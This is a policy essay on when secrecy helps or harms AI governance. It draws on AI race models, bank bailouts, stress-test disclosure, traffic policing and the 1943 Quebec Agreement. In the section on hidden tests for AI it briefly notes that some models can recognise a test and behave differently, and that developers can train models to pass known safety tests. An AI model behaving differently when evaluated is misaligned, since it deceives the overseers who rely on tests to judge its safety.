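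Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines two firms that can change how fast they develop AI at any time. Safety research advances steadily, and a disaster becomes possible when the stronger firm's released model gets ahead of that research. The firms may race, or they may "pace" themselves by advancing only as fast as safety research does. In one version, each firm releases a new model after a fixed delay, and its rival cannot see the model until then.

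To see why the delay matters, suppose two firms each earn $10 million a month while both pace themselves. One secretly speeds up and releases a better model, which raises its earnings to $14 million a month. The other notices and speeds up too, but its better model takes as long to reach customers as the cheater's did. After that, both firms race, and each earns $8 million a month, allowing for the risk of disaster.

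Over the two years after the release, the cheater would have earned $240 million by continuing to pace itself. If it cheats and the delay is *L* months, it earns 14*L* + 8(24 − *L*) = 192 + 6*L* million dollars, so cheating pays if the delay is longer than eight months.

In the full model, the effect of the delay depends on how dangerous racing is:

| Danger from racing | Can the firms keep pacing themselves? |
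|---|---|
| Low | No, even if each sees the other's new models quickly |
| Intermediate | Only if the delay is short enough |
| High | Yes, however long the delay, because the danger alone deters cheating |

Even when openness makes pacing possible, racing remains an equilibrium in this version of the model, because both firms will race if each expects the other to. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that a model creates no risk until its release. If a company's strongest models are dangerous while only its staff use them, a long delay before release does additional harm that this calculation leaves out.

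Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, finds a case in which partial openness can make a race more dangerous. In this case, a firm that stops can never restart, and neither firm is sure that the other would ever agree to stop. If news of a rival's stop takes a year to arrive, a firm that waits for it faces another year of danger, so it may prefer to stop first. If the news takes a month, waiting is less dangerous, and each firm may wait for the other. Very fast detection solves the problem, because a firm that stops can expect its rival to follow at once. At intermediate levels of trust, a modest improvement in monitoring could therefore make matters worse, even if a larger one would make them better.

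Models also differ on whether a firm can slow a race by going first. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. They find that adding firms makes the race faster and more dangerous, and that firms may race even when they expect winning to do them more harm than good, because they would suffer from a rival's disaster anyway.

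Research on market structure bears on secrecy because one of its proposed remedies is a public promise. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, if a company can convincingly commit to moving more slowly and spending more on safety, competitors should slow down too. A hidden promise could not have this effect, since competitors would not know of it.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is more pessimistic about a lab acting alone. When one lab slows to the speed that would suit all of them, the others slow only part of the way. Under different assumptions about the prize for winning, they might not slow at all. A rule that binds every lab reduces the risk much more than one lab slowing alone.

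States could also trade information for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the weaker rival agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can be self-enforcing if each side would lose more by breaking it than by keeping it. Sharing discoveries in this way is different from only letting a rival see how far ahead the leader is.

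### Showing a result and sharing the method

A company can announce a test score without explaining its methods. Competitors then learn that they are behind but still have to find their own way to catch up. In the public cases in Armstrong's and Emery-Xu's models, teams likewise see each other's capabilities but cannot copy them.

Gan considers what would happen if labs published the methods as well. In his example, three labs go from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, they take 18 months, and the probability of a catastrophe is 75 per cent. Under a common limit on the computing they use for research, they take 69 months, and the probability falls to about 4 per cent.

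If all three labs instead published each finding immediately, they would slow to the 69-month pace even without the limit. No lab could gain a competitive advantage by speeding up. Each lab's discoveries would also make its rivals' models more dangerous, and since a catastrophe anywhere would ruin every lab, each would have another reason to hold back. The AI Futures Project's plan to publish nearly all research relies on a similar argument about the prize for being first.

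Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent from the AI Futures Project, whose figures are judgements. Other inputs are his own assumptions. The example shows how publication could slow a race but is weak evidence of how much. Gan also recognises that real companies publish late, keep some research private and cannot stop foreign rivals from reading what they publish. A lab that published everything while its competitors did not would only help them catch up.

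The end of a race may call for different rules. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that verification slows a race during development but makes the final "breakout" stage less stable. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly find that private knowledge is safer in the last stages, when decisiveness is high. But a secret lead would also be most valuable then, so if an agreement stopped sharing evidence at that point, the parties could not catch a cheater in time.

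An inspector who reported only whether each side was below an agreed limit might avoid both dangers. Each side would learn whether the other was keeping its promise, but not how close the other was to overtaking it. This would work better if the limit were well short of the finish, because near the finish each side could infer that the race was close even from a report that both had complied.

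## What hidden rules and rescue plans do to incentives

A developer's precautions depend on what it expects from its own government as well as from its rivals. A government may keep a developer careful by hiding a plan to rescue it, but a penalty can't deter a developer that doesn't know about it. Economists have worked out these effects mainly for banks and speeding drivers, so applying their conclusions to AI companies is reasoning by analogy.

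### Rescues that companies do not expect

Suppose an AI company faces the same choice as the family on the flood plain. A safety measure would cost it $10 million and save it an average of $20 million in losses from accidents, but only $8 million if the government paid 60 per cent of those losses. The company will skip the measure if it knows that the government plans to pay, but buy it if it has never heard of the plan.

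A real company would probably suspect something. If it thinks there is a probability *q* that the government would rescue it, it expects the measure to save, in millions of dollars,

20 × (1 − 0.6*q*)

The company's expected saving is less than the measure's $10 million cost only when *q* is above five-sixths. A company that sees a 50% chance of a rescue expects to save $14 million and still buys the measure, so the secrecy does not have to be perfect. But secrecy preserves the incentive to buy cheap precautions much better than expensive ones. If the measure cost $18 million, it would still be worth buying, but the company would drop it if it thought the chance of a rescue was above one in six.

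A leak that convinces the company raises *q* to 1 and cuts the saving back to $8 million. A denial from the government would not undo this, because the government would deny having a secret plan whether or not it had one. Carrying out a rescue has much the same effect as a leak, since other companies will then expect one too. The companies whose conduct matters most are the most likely to learn of a plan early, because a plan to contain a runaway model would probably need help from the engineers who built it.

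A government's silence about rescues can do harm even when it has no plan to rescue anyone. A company that is 90 per cent sure of a rescue skips a precaution, even though the government would pay nothing. Hiding a rescue plan makes companies more careful only if revealing it would make them think a rescue more likely. If companies already overestimate their chances of rescue, the government would do better to announce what it will not pay for, provided that they believe the announcement.

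### Constructive ambiguity

Central banks have long had this problem as lenders of last resort, lending to troubled banks when nobody else will. Many deliberately leave it unclear which banks they would save, a policy economists call constructive ambiguity. *A dynamic analysis of bank bailouts and constructive ambiguity* argues that nobody would believe a threat never to rescue banks, because carrying it out would be too costly, while always rescuing them would encourage them to take risks. The lender therefore does best to rescue them with some probability in between. In the model, banks then exceed the required levels of capital (shareholders' money that can absorb losses) and easily sold assets, unless these are too expensive to hold.

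In *Optimal bail out policy, conditionality and constructive ambiguity*, Freixas (1999) makes rescue depend on how much uninsured debt a bank has issued. Because rescues are costly, the lender saves only some of the banks that meet this condition, chosen partly by chance. However, if a bank's failure would cost society too much, the best policy is always to save it, which Freixas takes as support for treating some banks as "too big to fail".

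A random rescue policy can encourage precautions without being secret. Suppose everybody knows that the government saves half of all failing companies, chosen at random. The safety measure is then worth $14 million to the company, so the company buys it. A leak would not change this, because companies already know the odds and even the government doesn't know in advance which ones it will save. A secret plan to save every company produces the same precautions only while companies are mistaken about the plan. The banking research therefore supports uncertainty much more strongly than secrecy.

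Uncertainty about a rescue improves a company's incentives only if the government would sometimes refuse one. Freixas and Parigi point out in *Rules vs. discretion in times of financial innovation* that a regulator may prefer to rescue a bank once it is in trouble, even though expecting a rescue gives managers the wrong incentives beforehand. Suppose the failure of a leading AI company would cost a country $50 billion and a rescue would cost $30 billion. The government will choose the rescue every time, and a company that can estimate the two figures can predict this even if the rescue plan stays secret. A developer whose models run in hospitals, banks and the army might well be in this position.

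### Containing an accident without protecting the company

A government can limit the damage from an AI accident without compensating the company that caused it, just as it can protect a bank's depositors while the shareholders lose everything. Suppose an emergency team would prevent 60 per cent of the damage in the earlier example, at an average cost to the government of $5 million. The $10 million safety measure would then be worth buying, because it would save $13 million in total: $8 million in damage for the company and $5 million in emergency work for the government. But the company counts only its own $8 million, which is less than the measure costs.

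If the government promised to charge the company for the emergency team, the company would buy the measure, because doing so would save it $13 million. The government could then publish the plan without encouraging carelessness, and hospitals and network operators could rehearse their part in it. Charging the company would create the same incentive as a secret rescue plan without depending on anyone's ignorance, which is a serious objection to keeping such plans secret. However, this only works if the company can pay the bill.

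Publicising a rescue plan also calms people, which a secret plan cannot do because they don't know it exists. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve (the Fed), worked at the Treasury in 2009 when regulators first tested whether the largest American banks could survive a worse recession. Barr (2025), in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*, recalls that a government backstop played a big role in the test's success. Ten of the 19 banks had to raise $75 billion between them, and nine of the ten found private investors within six months.

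States can become careless in the same way as companies. A country might not fund its own emergency team if it expected an ally to contain any failure, much as rivals in race models rely on each other's precautions. If the ally keeps its plan secret, the country has more reason to prepare for itself. But it may also count on help that the plan does not include, such as when an American plan covers only American networks. The two countries' teams could also get in each other's way, for example if one cuts a connection that the other's hospitals need. The ally could reduce these risks by privately telling the country what it would not do, without revealing the rest.

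### Threats have to be known

The economist Thomas Schelling, who studied nuclear strategy, stressed that a commitment can influence an opponent only if the opponent knows about it. Suppose a company would gain $5 million by breaking a limit on training runs. The penalty is $100 million, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the regulator will notice. A company that knows this faces an expected penalty of $10 million, so it obeys. If the penalty is secret and the company thinks there is only a 30 per cent chance that it exists, the expected penalty falls to $3 million and the company breaks the limit. If the regulator notices, it must either punish the company under a rule it could not have read or let the breach pass.

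A secret threat can still be useful for other reasons. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system meant to ensure nuclear retaliation even if an attack killed the country's leaders. Because the Soviet Union did not announce it, Perimeter could do little to deter an American attack, but it may have made Soviet leaders less inclined to launch their missiles on a false alarm. A secret ability to shut down a data centre would not make the owner more careful, but it might similarly let officials wait for better evidence before they acted.

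Governments can announce the penalty for breaking a rule and hide how they would detect a breach. Two states might agree to cut off the supply of chips to any third country that exceeded a training limit. If they kept the whole agreement secret, the third country would learn of the penalty only after exceeding the limit. They could deter the country and still protect their sources by announcing the penalty but not which satellites or informants they relied on.

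When a regulator can punish only a few offenders, warnings become more valuable. Suppose each of ten companies gains $4 million a year by breaking a rule, the penalty is $10 million, and the regulator can bring only two cases a year. If all ten break the rule, each has a 20 per cent chance of paying and expects to lose $2 million, so all ten carry on. If only two break it, both pay $10 million, and neither would do it again. The regulator can end the violations by telling two companies that it will pursue them first. Once they comply, it can add two more names to the list, and so on until all ten comply.

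If the list were secret, each company would go back to assuming a 20 per cent chance of punishment. Kleiman and Kilmer (2009), in *The dynamics of deterrence*, use game theory to reach the same general conclusion that concentrating punishment can reduce the amount needed to secure compliance, especially if warnings come first. Frontier AI has few developers, which makes such a list easy to manage. But the small number is also likely to make the regulator reluctant to punish any of them severely, and companies that sense this will ignore the warnings.

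### When to announce where inspectors will look

Traffic police face a similar choice about whether to reveal their positions. *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2004) argues that they should announce their positions when they have few officers, and keep them secret when they have many or when the fine is high compared with the benefit of speeding.

Suppose a driver uses ten stretches of road. Speeding on each is worth $10 to her, and the fine is $30. With one hidden patrol, the expected fine for speeding is $3 a stretch, so she speeds everywhere. If the police say where the patrol is, she at least slows down there. With four hidden patrols, the expected fine rises to $12 a stretch, so she obeys the limit everywhere.

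| Police deployment | Share of driving within the limit if drivers know the positions | Share if the positions are secret |
|---|---|---|
| One patrol every day | 10% | 0% |
| Two patrols every day | 20% | 0% |
| Four patrols every day | 40% | 100% |
| Four patrols on alternate days, which the police announce | 20% | 50% |

The second and fourth rows use the same number of officers, and announcing the days while hiding the positions gives the best result for that number. *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) likewise finds that occasional periods of intense policing can be part of the best strategy, and traffic data from the Belgian police support several implications of the theory. An AI regulator with few staff could announce that it would inspect every large developer in a given month, but not which safeguards it would check.

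The size of the penalty matters as much as the number of inspectors. In the example, a fine of $120 would make one hidden patrol as effective as four. California's maximum fine of $1 million would hardly deter a large AI developer that had a one in ten chance of paying it. The EU's maximum, which rises with a company's turnover, could make unannounced checks much more effective.

Developers also differ in how easily they can prepare. The later version of Lazear's paper, *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006), recommends telling people who find learning difficult exactly what a test requires, because they may learn very little from a vague syllabus. People who learn easily cover more if they don't know what will be tested. By this reasoning, a regulator might give a small AI company a precise list of safeguards and test a large one on anything it should reasonably have considered.

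A regulator could also make the exact limit uncertain. Jelnov and Klunover (2021), in *Speed limits*, model a regulator that fines anyone whose harmful activity exceeds a certain level, without knowing how much each person gains from it. Under certain conditions, setting the limit at random reduces harm more than fixing it does, even if strict enforcement would cost nothing. A developer that doesn't know the exact limit may leave a wider margin below it. As with rescues by lot, the regulator could publish the method and keep only the outcome uncertain.

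### What banks do when they cannot see the test

The best-documented dispute about hidden tests concerns American banks. In a stress test, the Federal Reserve uses mathematical models to estimate how much each large bank would lose in an imaginary recession. Since 2020, the results have helped determine how much capital each bank must hold, so banks have a strong interest in knowing how the models work.

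A secret model can discourage useful lending. Suppose a bank would earn $3 million from lending to a new industry, and failing the test would cost it $20 million. If the bank thinks these loans have a 20 per cent chance of making it fail, its expected loss from failing is $4 million. That is more than it would earn, so it refuses to lend, even if it would have passed. If the bank could see the model and knew it would pass, it would make the loans. But it could also find and make dangerous loans that the model wrongly classifies as safe.

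In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, Leitner and Williams (2023) analyse whether a regulator should show banks the model it uses to test them. A regulator that keeps its model secret can encourage useful investment by making the test easier, but revealing some information may still be better, for example if banks have a high appetite for risk or if a shortage of capital does little damage. In a 2017 version, Leitner and Williams find that when a bank's failure of the test is costly to society, secrecy can be the wrong choice if the cost to the bank itself is very high or very low. This is probably because a bank with a lot to lose avoids even good loans, while a bank with little to lose takes bad risks whether or not it can see the model.

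Secrecy also makes it harder to find mistakes in bank stress tests. Kupiec argues in *A regulatory stress test to-do list* that outsiders cannot verify the accuracy of confidential models, and uses data from the 2008 crisis to show how inaccurate models could misdirect banks' resources.

### The Fed opens its models

The Fed described its models only broadly until 2018. From 2019, it explained certain equations and showed how the models treated imaginary sets of loans, but it still did not reveal the full models, according to Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020). In December 2024, banking associations sued for more disclosure. The Fed had just promised changes, partly because it expected the lawsuit.

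In October 2025, the Federal Reserve published the equations, variables and coefficients of each of its stress-test models (American Banker, *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models*). Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, acknowledged the legal threat but argued that public comment would make the tests fairer and more reliable (FindKnowDo, *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*). In February 2026, the Fed left banks' capital buffers unchanged until 2027 so that it could first use the comments to correct the models (Federal Reserve, 2026).

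The Fed's board approved the final rules by six votes to one on 30 September 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Every year, the Fed will ask the public to comment on its hypothetical recessions and on any important change to the models. From 2028, it will average each bank's results over two years. The Fed expects the changes to make capital requirements about 50 per cent less volatile without materially changing their total, according to TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*. On 3 December, the banking associations told the court that they were dropping their case, according to Hill's (2026) *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul*.

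Barr cast the only vote against the rules, having given his reasons a year earlier in his *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025). He expects banks to buy assets whose risks the models underestimate, and to make their accounts look safer at the time of the test. If many banks buy the same assets, one shock could hurt them all. They may also neglect their own risk management and rely on the Fed's models, which would create a "model monoculture". He also thinks public comment will gradually weaken the test, because banks will object only to the parts of a model that raise their requirements.

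His best example of gaming comes from the late 2010s, when some banks bought short-term financial contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. The contracts were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and they reduced some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. In a real downturn, the banks could not have afforded to keep renewing them. The Fed still kept much of its modelling secret at the time, but this did not stop the banks, because they needed to know only roughly what kind of recession to expect. Supervisors eventually dealt with the problem by looking at what the banks were doing.

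Barr also calculated that three of the new models would have made banks look about $115 billion better capitalised in the 2024 or 2025 test. The effect comes from changing the models, not from publishing them, and the Fed said that changes to another model would largely offset it. When the Fed froze the capital buffers in February, Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, cited the decision as proof that public comment was already making the tests stagnate. A pause during the first round of comments is weak evidence of a lasting problem. The first test under the new rules is due in 2027, so nobody yet knows how much full disclosure will lead banks to game the tests, and the Fed cannot make the details secret again if Barr turns out to be right.

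Barr would prefer to separate the stress test from the capital rules. The Fed would set capital requirements through a public regulation and use the test mainly to find weaknesses, so it would have no legal duty to publish the models, though it would still publish each bank's results. He concedes that general capital rules would fit individual banks less well. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official, also wants the test to become a flexible tool for supervisors, according to 鲍 in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*.

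### Hidden tests for AI models

An AI developer that knows the questions in a safety test can train a model to answer them without making it safer in other respects. If every developer trained for the same published test, their models might also share the same weaknesses, as Barr fears for banks. Keeping the questions secret prevents such training. But a developer may then hold back a useful model, such as one that helps hospitals find flaws in their software, because it cannot tell whether the model would cross a classified threshold.

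Barr's proposal suggests a way to separate rules from tests. A regulator could publish the duties every developer must meet, such as protecting a model's weights and reporting incidents, and use unannounced tests to look for weaknesses. A failed test would lead to more questions and checks. If the result could stop a release, the developer would have a much stronger claim to see the test method and challenge it.

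Secrecy may work less well for AI than for banks because some AI models can recognise a test and behave differently, whereas a bank's loans do not change when an examiner looks at them. A regulator can hide the questions from the developer's staff and still get a misleading answer from the model. To avoid this, it would have to make the test resemble ordinary use, or study records of what the model did when nobody was testing it.

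A hidden test can also mislead an allied state. If the ally knows American officials have examined a model but not what they examined it for, it may assume the model is safe for its hospitals and power stations and skip its own tests. The American test might have covered only cyberattacks. A public list of the subjects tested would prevent this mistake without revealing the questions.

### Where the comparison with banks fails

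A central bank can create money and lend it to a failing bank within hours, and most of the harm from a bank failure is financial. No government can reverse an AI accident that kills large numbers of people or recall a stolen model once criminals have copied it. The formula for the unexpected rescue does not apply to these losses, because a government cannot absorb a share of them. A company or an allied state may still take fewer precautions because it trusts an emergency plan that nobody has tried against a real failure.

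Constructive ambiguity also requires the lender to let some banks fail, so that the others take the risk seriously. A government could not reasonably leave an AI catastrophe uncontained as a lesson to other developers. It would use any emergency plan that might work, and companies know this. It could still leave them unsure whether it would bail out the company responsible afterwards, so ambiguity makes more sense for financial bailouts than for plans to protect the public.

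The policing models rely on repetition. Drivers learn from fines, and police move their patrols when they see where people speed. If there may be no second chance after the first serious violation, a regulator has to punish earlier and smaller breaches, such as an unreported training run or a missing safeguard. AI developers need to know about those penalties in advance, so secrecy is even less useful for deterring them than for deterring speeding drivers.

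Very large losses also weaken the case for hiding a rescue plan, because a company can ignore any damage beyond its own worth even if it expects no rescue. Suppose an AI company has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $20 billion of damage, an expected loss of $20 million, and a $10 million measure would remove the risk. If the company is worth only $5 billion, its own expected loss is $5 million. It skips the measure even if it is certain that nobody will rescue it, so keeping a rescue plan secret cannot correct this. The government would have to require the measure, or make the company carry enough insurance to pay for the damage, and check that it had complied before it ran the model.

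## Who is kept uninformed, and what follows

A government usually needs a law to make AI developers carry insurance, and only the legislature can pass one. Other groups left out of a secret arrangement can also provide something its members need. Courts can settle disputes, allies can withhold chips, junior officials can spot errors, and the public can give or refuse its consent. The United States and Britain did without nearly all of this help when they made a secret agreement on atomic weapons during the Second World War.

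### The Quebec Agreement of 1943

Britain began serious work on an atomic bomb before the United States, but by 1943 the American project was far ahead and had stopped sharing information. Winston Churchill pressed Franklin Roosevelt to resume cooperation, and they signed a short document at a conference in Quebec on 19 August. The *Quebec Agreement* (1943) refers to the bomb project only by its British code name, "Tube Alloys". It had five main terms:

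- Neither country would use the weapon against the other.
- Neither would use it against anyone else without the other's consent.
- Neither would give information about it to third parties without the other's consent.
- The US president would decide what commercial benefits Britain could draw from the work after the war.
- A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would oversee the collaboration. Scientists working on the same problems would exchange information fully, but the committee had to approve any exchange about building and running large plants.

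Churchill later told the House of Commons that the agreement was too secret to reveal to Parliament, so the question of ratifying it never arose. He named only two other ministers who knew of it, the foreign secretary and the minister in charge of the British project (Hansard, 1954). Herbert Morrison, a member of the wartime cabinet, first said that everyone entitled to know had known. After checking, he corrected himself in a statement recorded in Hansard, saying that Churchill had neither informed the cabinet nor sought its authority. Churchill said he had sent the cabinet a telegram, but that an official had struck the words "Tube Alloys" out of the records in red ink.

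Roosevelt did not tell Congress, and he told few of his own officials. A second memorandum, which Roosevelt and Churchill signed in September 1944 at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, promised that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat. When Roosevelt died, the officials responsible had no authenticated copy, and the secretary of war had to ask the British for a photocopy. The American original turned up years later among the papers of Roosevelt's naval aide, apparently because someone had assumed that the code name "Tube Alloys" had to do with ships.

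### How Congress outlawed a promise it had never seen

In November 1945, the American, British and Canadian leaders signed a new memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy. Britain wanted to produce plutonium and asked for help with the plants. According to Arneson's State Department memorandum, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, President Truman replied that nobody had told him the phrase covered plant designs. He thought he had promised only to share basic science.

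A Senate committee under Brien McMahon drafted the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946. The act stopped the government from sharing secret technical data with any foreign country, including Britain. British scientists lost access even to papers they had written themselves. In January 1947, Britain decided to build its own bomb, and full cooperation did not resume until Congress amended the act in 1958.

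Clement Attlee, who succeeded Churchill as prime minister in 1945, could have told McMahon about the agreement. He later explained in Hansard that he had no reason to suspect that the US government had kept it from its senators. This mistake is easy to make when an agreement is secret, because neither government can see what the other has told its legislature.

Churchill showed McMahon the agreement in January 1952. He later claimed McMahon had said at once that there would have been no act if the senators had seen it. This is weak evidence, since McMahon had died by then and Churchill was using the remark to attack Attlee's party. In public, McMahon said only that nobody had told his committee about the wartime agreements, and that Congress could now reconsider.

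Two facts suggest that a better-informed Congress would still have refused to share. The talks with Britain had broken down in April 1946, before the act passed, because Truman's officials did not want to help build plutonium plants in a country so exposed to attack. The agreement was also already partly known. A British member of Parliament says in Hansard (1951) that he gave details of it on 30 October 1945.

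Legislators who learned the terms did not become more generous, either. Senators Vandenberg and Hickenlooper had both sat on McMahon's Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy, as a 1945 hearing record shows. When they discussed the agreement with officials in November 1947, they focused on the clause that required British consent before the United States could use the bomb. Forrestal's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that the State Department planned to scrap the clause and obtain most of Britain's uranium. Vandenberg said he would propose conditions on aid to Britain if the department failed. Papers Past's *U.K Canada And A-Bomb* reports that in July 1949 most members of Congress's joint committee on atomic energy still opposed giving Britain information about the bomb.

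Congress might therefore have repudiated the agreement openly if it had known about it. Even an open repudiation would have helped Britain, which spent months asking for information it was never likely to get. The breakdown also hurt the United States. Under an interim deal, the two countries split new uranium ore equally, so stocks piled up in Britain while the American programme ran short. In January 1948, a new arrangement replaced the Quebec Agreement. The United States received all the uranium from the Belgian Congo for two years and much of the British stockpile, while Britain got an exchange of information in nine areas.

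The same thing could happen with AI. Bessent expects an exchange of model-testing methods with China. If a president secretly promised China that exchange, Congress could ban the export of those methods without realising that it was breaking an agreement. China might reasonably see the ban as bad faith.

### What governments have to disclose

Congress passed the Case-Zablocki Act in 1972, after a Senate subcommittee uncovered undisclosed military commitments in countries such as Laos and Thailand. The act required the executive to send Congress the text of any international agreement within 60 days of its taking effect. It covered only binding agreements, so officials could avoid it by describing a promise as political.

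Amendments that took effect in 2023 made this harder. The State Department must now report every month to congressional leaders as well as the foreign affairs committees. Its reports must include non-binding documents that could significantly affect American foreign policy, and explain the legal authority for each agreement. It does not have to publish classified texts.

A written understanding with China to pause AI training would almost certainly be important enough to report, even if both governments called it non-binding. But the amended act exempts non-binding documents that defence and intelligence agencies make under their own authority. The National Security Agency already sets the secret threshold in the American review of frontier models, so a president might try to make the deal through an intelligence agency. A spoken understanding may also fall outside the reporting requirement,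 because it leaves no document to send. The act also relies on the executive to report its own agreements, and does not void those that go unreported.

Article 102 of the UN Charter requires members to register every international agreement with the United Nations, which publishes it. An unregistered agreement still binds its parties, but they cannot invoke it before the International Court of Justice or any other UN organ. In a 1994 case between Qatar and Bahrain, the court treated the signed minutes of a meeting as a binding agreement and said that failing to register an agreement does not affect its validity.

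This sanction would hardly affect the United States and China, because neither accepts the court's general jurisdiction and each can veto resolutions in the Security Council. A smaller member, such as the Netherlands, would lose more. Any party can also register an agreement on its own, so a state that felt cheated could make the text public and then rely on it in court, if the court had jurisdiction.

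Article 102 did influence American officials in 1946. Britain proposed recording the terms of cooperation in the minutes of the joint committee, but the Americans replied that they would still have to report the change to the United Nations. They feared that publicity would damage UN talks on the international control of atomic energy. Yet in January 1948, the same governments recorded a new arrangement in the committee's minutes and kept it secret. By then the UN talks had stalled and the United States wanted uranium. The article had delayed a secret agreement only while American officials had another reason to avoid one.

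### Allies and states outside the agreement

A government that makes several secret promises may find that they conflict. In 1944, American officials learned that Britain had promised to share nuclear information with France after the war in return for the use of French patents. The Quebec Agreement forbade Britain from sharing such information without American consent. The United States and Canada objected, and Britain broke its promise to France. French leaders could not have pointed out the conflict earlier, because they had never seen the Quebec Agreement.

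An American agreement with China on AI could cause similar trouble. Suppose it required both governments to keep quiet about a dangerous flaw until engineers had fixed it, but the United States had already promised Japan immediate warnings. American officials would have to break one of the promises. If they broke the one to Japan, Japan would not know it had a reason to complain.

Allies also control things that members of an agreement might need. A Dutch company makes the machines that produce the most advanced chips. If the United States wanted to stop a third country from exceeding a secret limit, it might ask the Dutch government to block a sale. It would have to invent a reason, and the Dutch might decide it did not justify the lost revenue. If they knew about the limit, they might agree, or at least ask for something in return.

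A treaty binds only the states that consent to it. A Gulf state outside a secret agreement might host an American company's data centre and invite the company to do a training run there that it could not do at home. The state's officials would not know that they were undermining the agreement, and neither member could openly ask them to stop.

### What Soviet negotiators did not know

Governments sometimes keep secrets from the officials who negotiate for them. TIME's *SMILES AND SUSPICION AT SALT* (1969) reported that deputy foreign minister Vladimir Semenov led the Soviet side when the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) with the United States opened in Helsinki in November 1969. At one session, Semenov became confused about which was larger, the American Minuteman missile or the Soviet SS-9, which was about five times as heavy. General Nikolai Ogarkov, the senior officer in his delegation,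 broke protocol to correct him.

Ogarkov then asked a senior American delegate to stop discussing Soviet weapons in such detail, because "such matters need not concern our civilian colleagues." The Washington Monthly's *Cold Dawn and the Mind of Kissinger* gives this wording, but the story seems to originate in *Cold Dawn*, John Newhouse's 1973 history of the talks. Newhouse relied largely on American sources, so Ogarkov's exact words are uncertain.

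Soviet participants later supported this point. One recalls in a transcript from the National Security Archive that the military did not always tell the negotiators the whole story, though he adds that the officers in the delegation may not have known it themselves. In another transcript from the archive, a speaker claims that no Soviet diplomat, not even a top ambassador, knew the country's military doctrine, except that it was supposedly defensive. The speaker says this made things "very complicated and very simple", presumably because diplomats could not judge what their own forces would lose under a proposed limit, but also had little to do except follow instructions.

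The Soviet side therefore relied on the Americans for figures on both arsenals, and even used American names for Soviet missiles. This gave the American delegation an advantage in framing proposals, and made it harder for Soviet civilians to challenge their own generals. The Christian Science Monitor's *The Soviet style of negotiation* reported in the 1980s that Soviet civilians had become much better informed, but that American delegations still tended to know more about both sides' weapons.

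The talks still produced a treaty on missile defences and a five-year freeze on missile launchers in 1972. American satellites could count Soviet launchers, so the negotiators had reasonably good figures, whatever the Soviet military told its own diplomats.

Negotiators on AI may not know how much computing a company needs to give a model a certain ability. A satellite can photograph a data centre, but it cannot reveal that amount. If Chinese companies had found a much more efficient method and told only their military, Chinese diplomats could sincerely propose a computing limit that did not restrict China at all, and nobody at the table could correct them.

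Officials needed to carry out an agreement can undermine it if they do not know it exists. An export official unaware of a training limit might approve a chip shipment that lets a foreign company exceed it. An energy department might subsidise power for a data centre that the agreement was meant to prevent.

### The public and late disclosure

Britain had wanted a say over the use of the bomb partly because it would be exposed to reprisals in a European war, as a State Department official told the two senators in 1947. The arrangement of January 1948 removed the requirement for British consent, and in July American bombers arrived at bases in eastern England. The British public, including people living near the bases, could not protest the loss of the veto because neither government had told them it existed.

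Churchill published the Quebec Agreement on 5 April 1954, more than six years after it had lapsed, when people could blame somebody for it but could no longer change it. He said he was disclosing it only to prove that his government was not to blame for Britain's weak position. The debate turned into a shouting match about which party had given up more. A week later, one member argued in Hansard that people whose lives depended on such agreements were entitled to know what the government had done in their name.

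To give voters any influence over the veto, a disclosure clause would have had to take effect before 1948.

### Can a few informed people provide oversight?

Supporters of secrecy can reply that a government can be accountable without informing everyone. It can brief a few legislators who can withhold money or demand changes, and let a court hear disputes in private. This should give the government most of the benefit of outside criticism with much less risk of a leak.

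The talks that ended the Quebec Agreement offer some support for this view. American officials consulted the joint committee of Congress before negotiating with Britain, and Vandenberg's threat to attach conditions to aid gave them a strong reason to listen. They then obtained most of what the senators wanted.

The committee was briefed less well on the result. It heard about it on 21 January 1948, two weeks after the arrangement took effect. In his notes for the briefing, *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)* (1948), Lovett hoped that members would not need their own copies of the text. He also told the committee that, according to his lawyers, the chosen form did not require the Senate's approval. The committee had secured American interests as its members understood them, but none of them represented the British public, and they had little reason to ask whether an ally should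 keep a say over the use of the bomb.

A court that sits in secret can also approve a programme that an open court would reject. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court hears requests for surveillance in private. From 2006, it approved orders that made phone companies hand over records of millions of Americans' calls. The intelligence committees in Congress knew about the orders, but members who objected could not explain why in public. In 2013, Edward Snowden revealed the programme, and the court noted that no phone company had ever challenged the orders. Two years later, after an open hearing in a case brought by customers, a federal appeals court ruled that the law did not permit the programme.

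The secret court worked somewhat better when a company objected. Yahoo challenged a different set of surveillance orders in 2007. It lost, and the government threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day, but it got a hearing and an appeal. This suggests that selective briefing depends on including someone whom the secret rule would hurt. A leading AI company might be a poor choice, because a secret limit that also held back its smaller competitors could benefit it.

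To oversee an AI agreement, legislators would need not only to be briefed but also to keep a copy of the text, employ technical staff who could examine the threshold, and hear from companies that opposed it. They would also need a way to act on objections, such as the power to end the secrecy by vote. Each of these measures adds people who could leak the agreement, so supporters of secrecy have to choose between keeping the group small and keeping it well informed.

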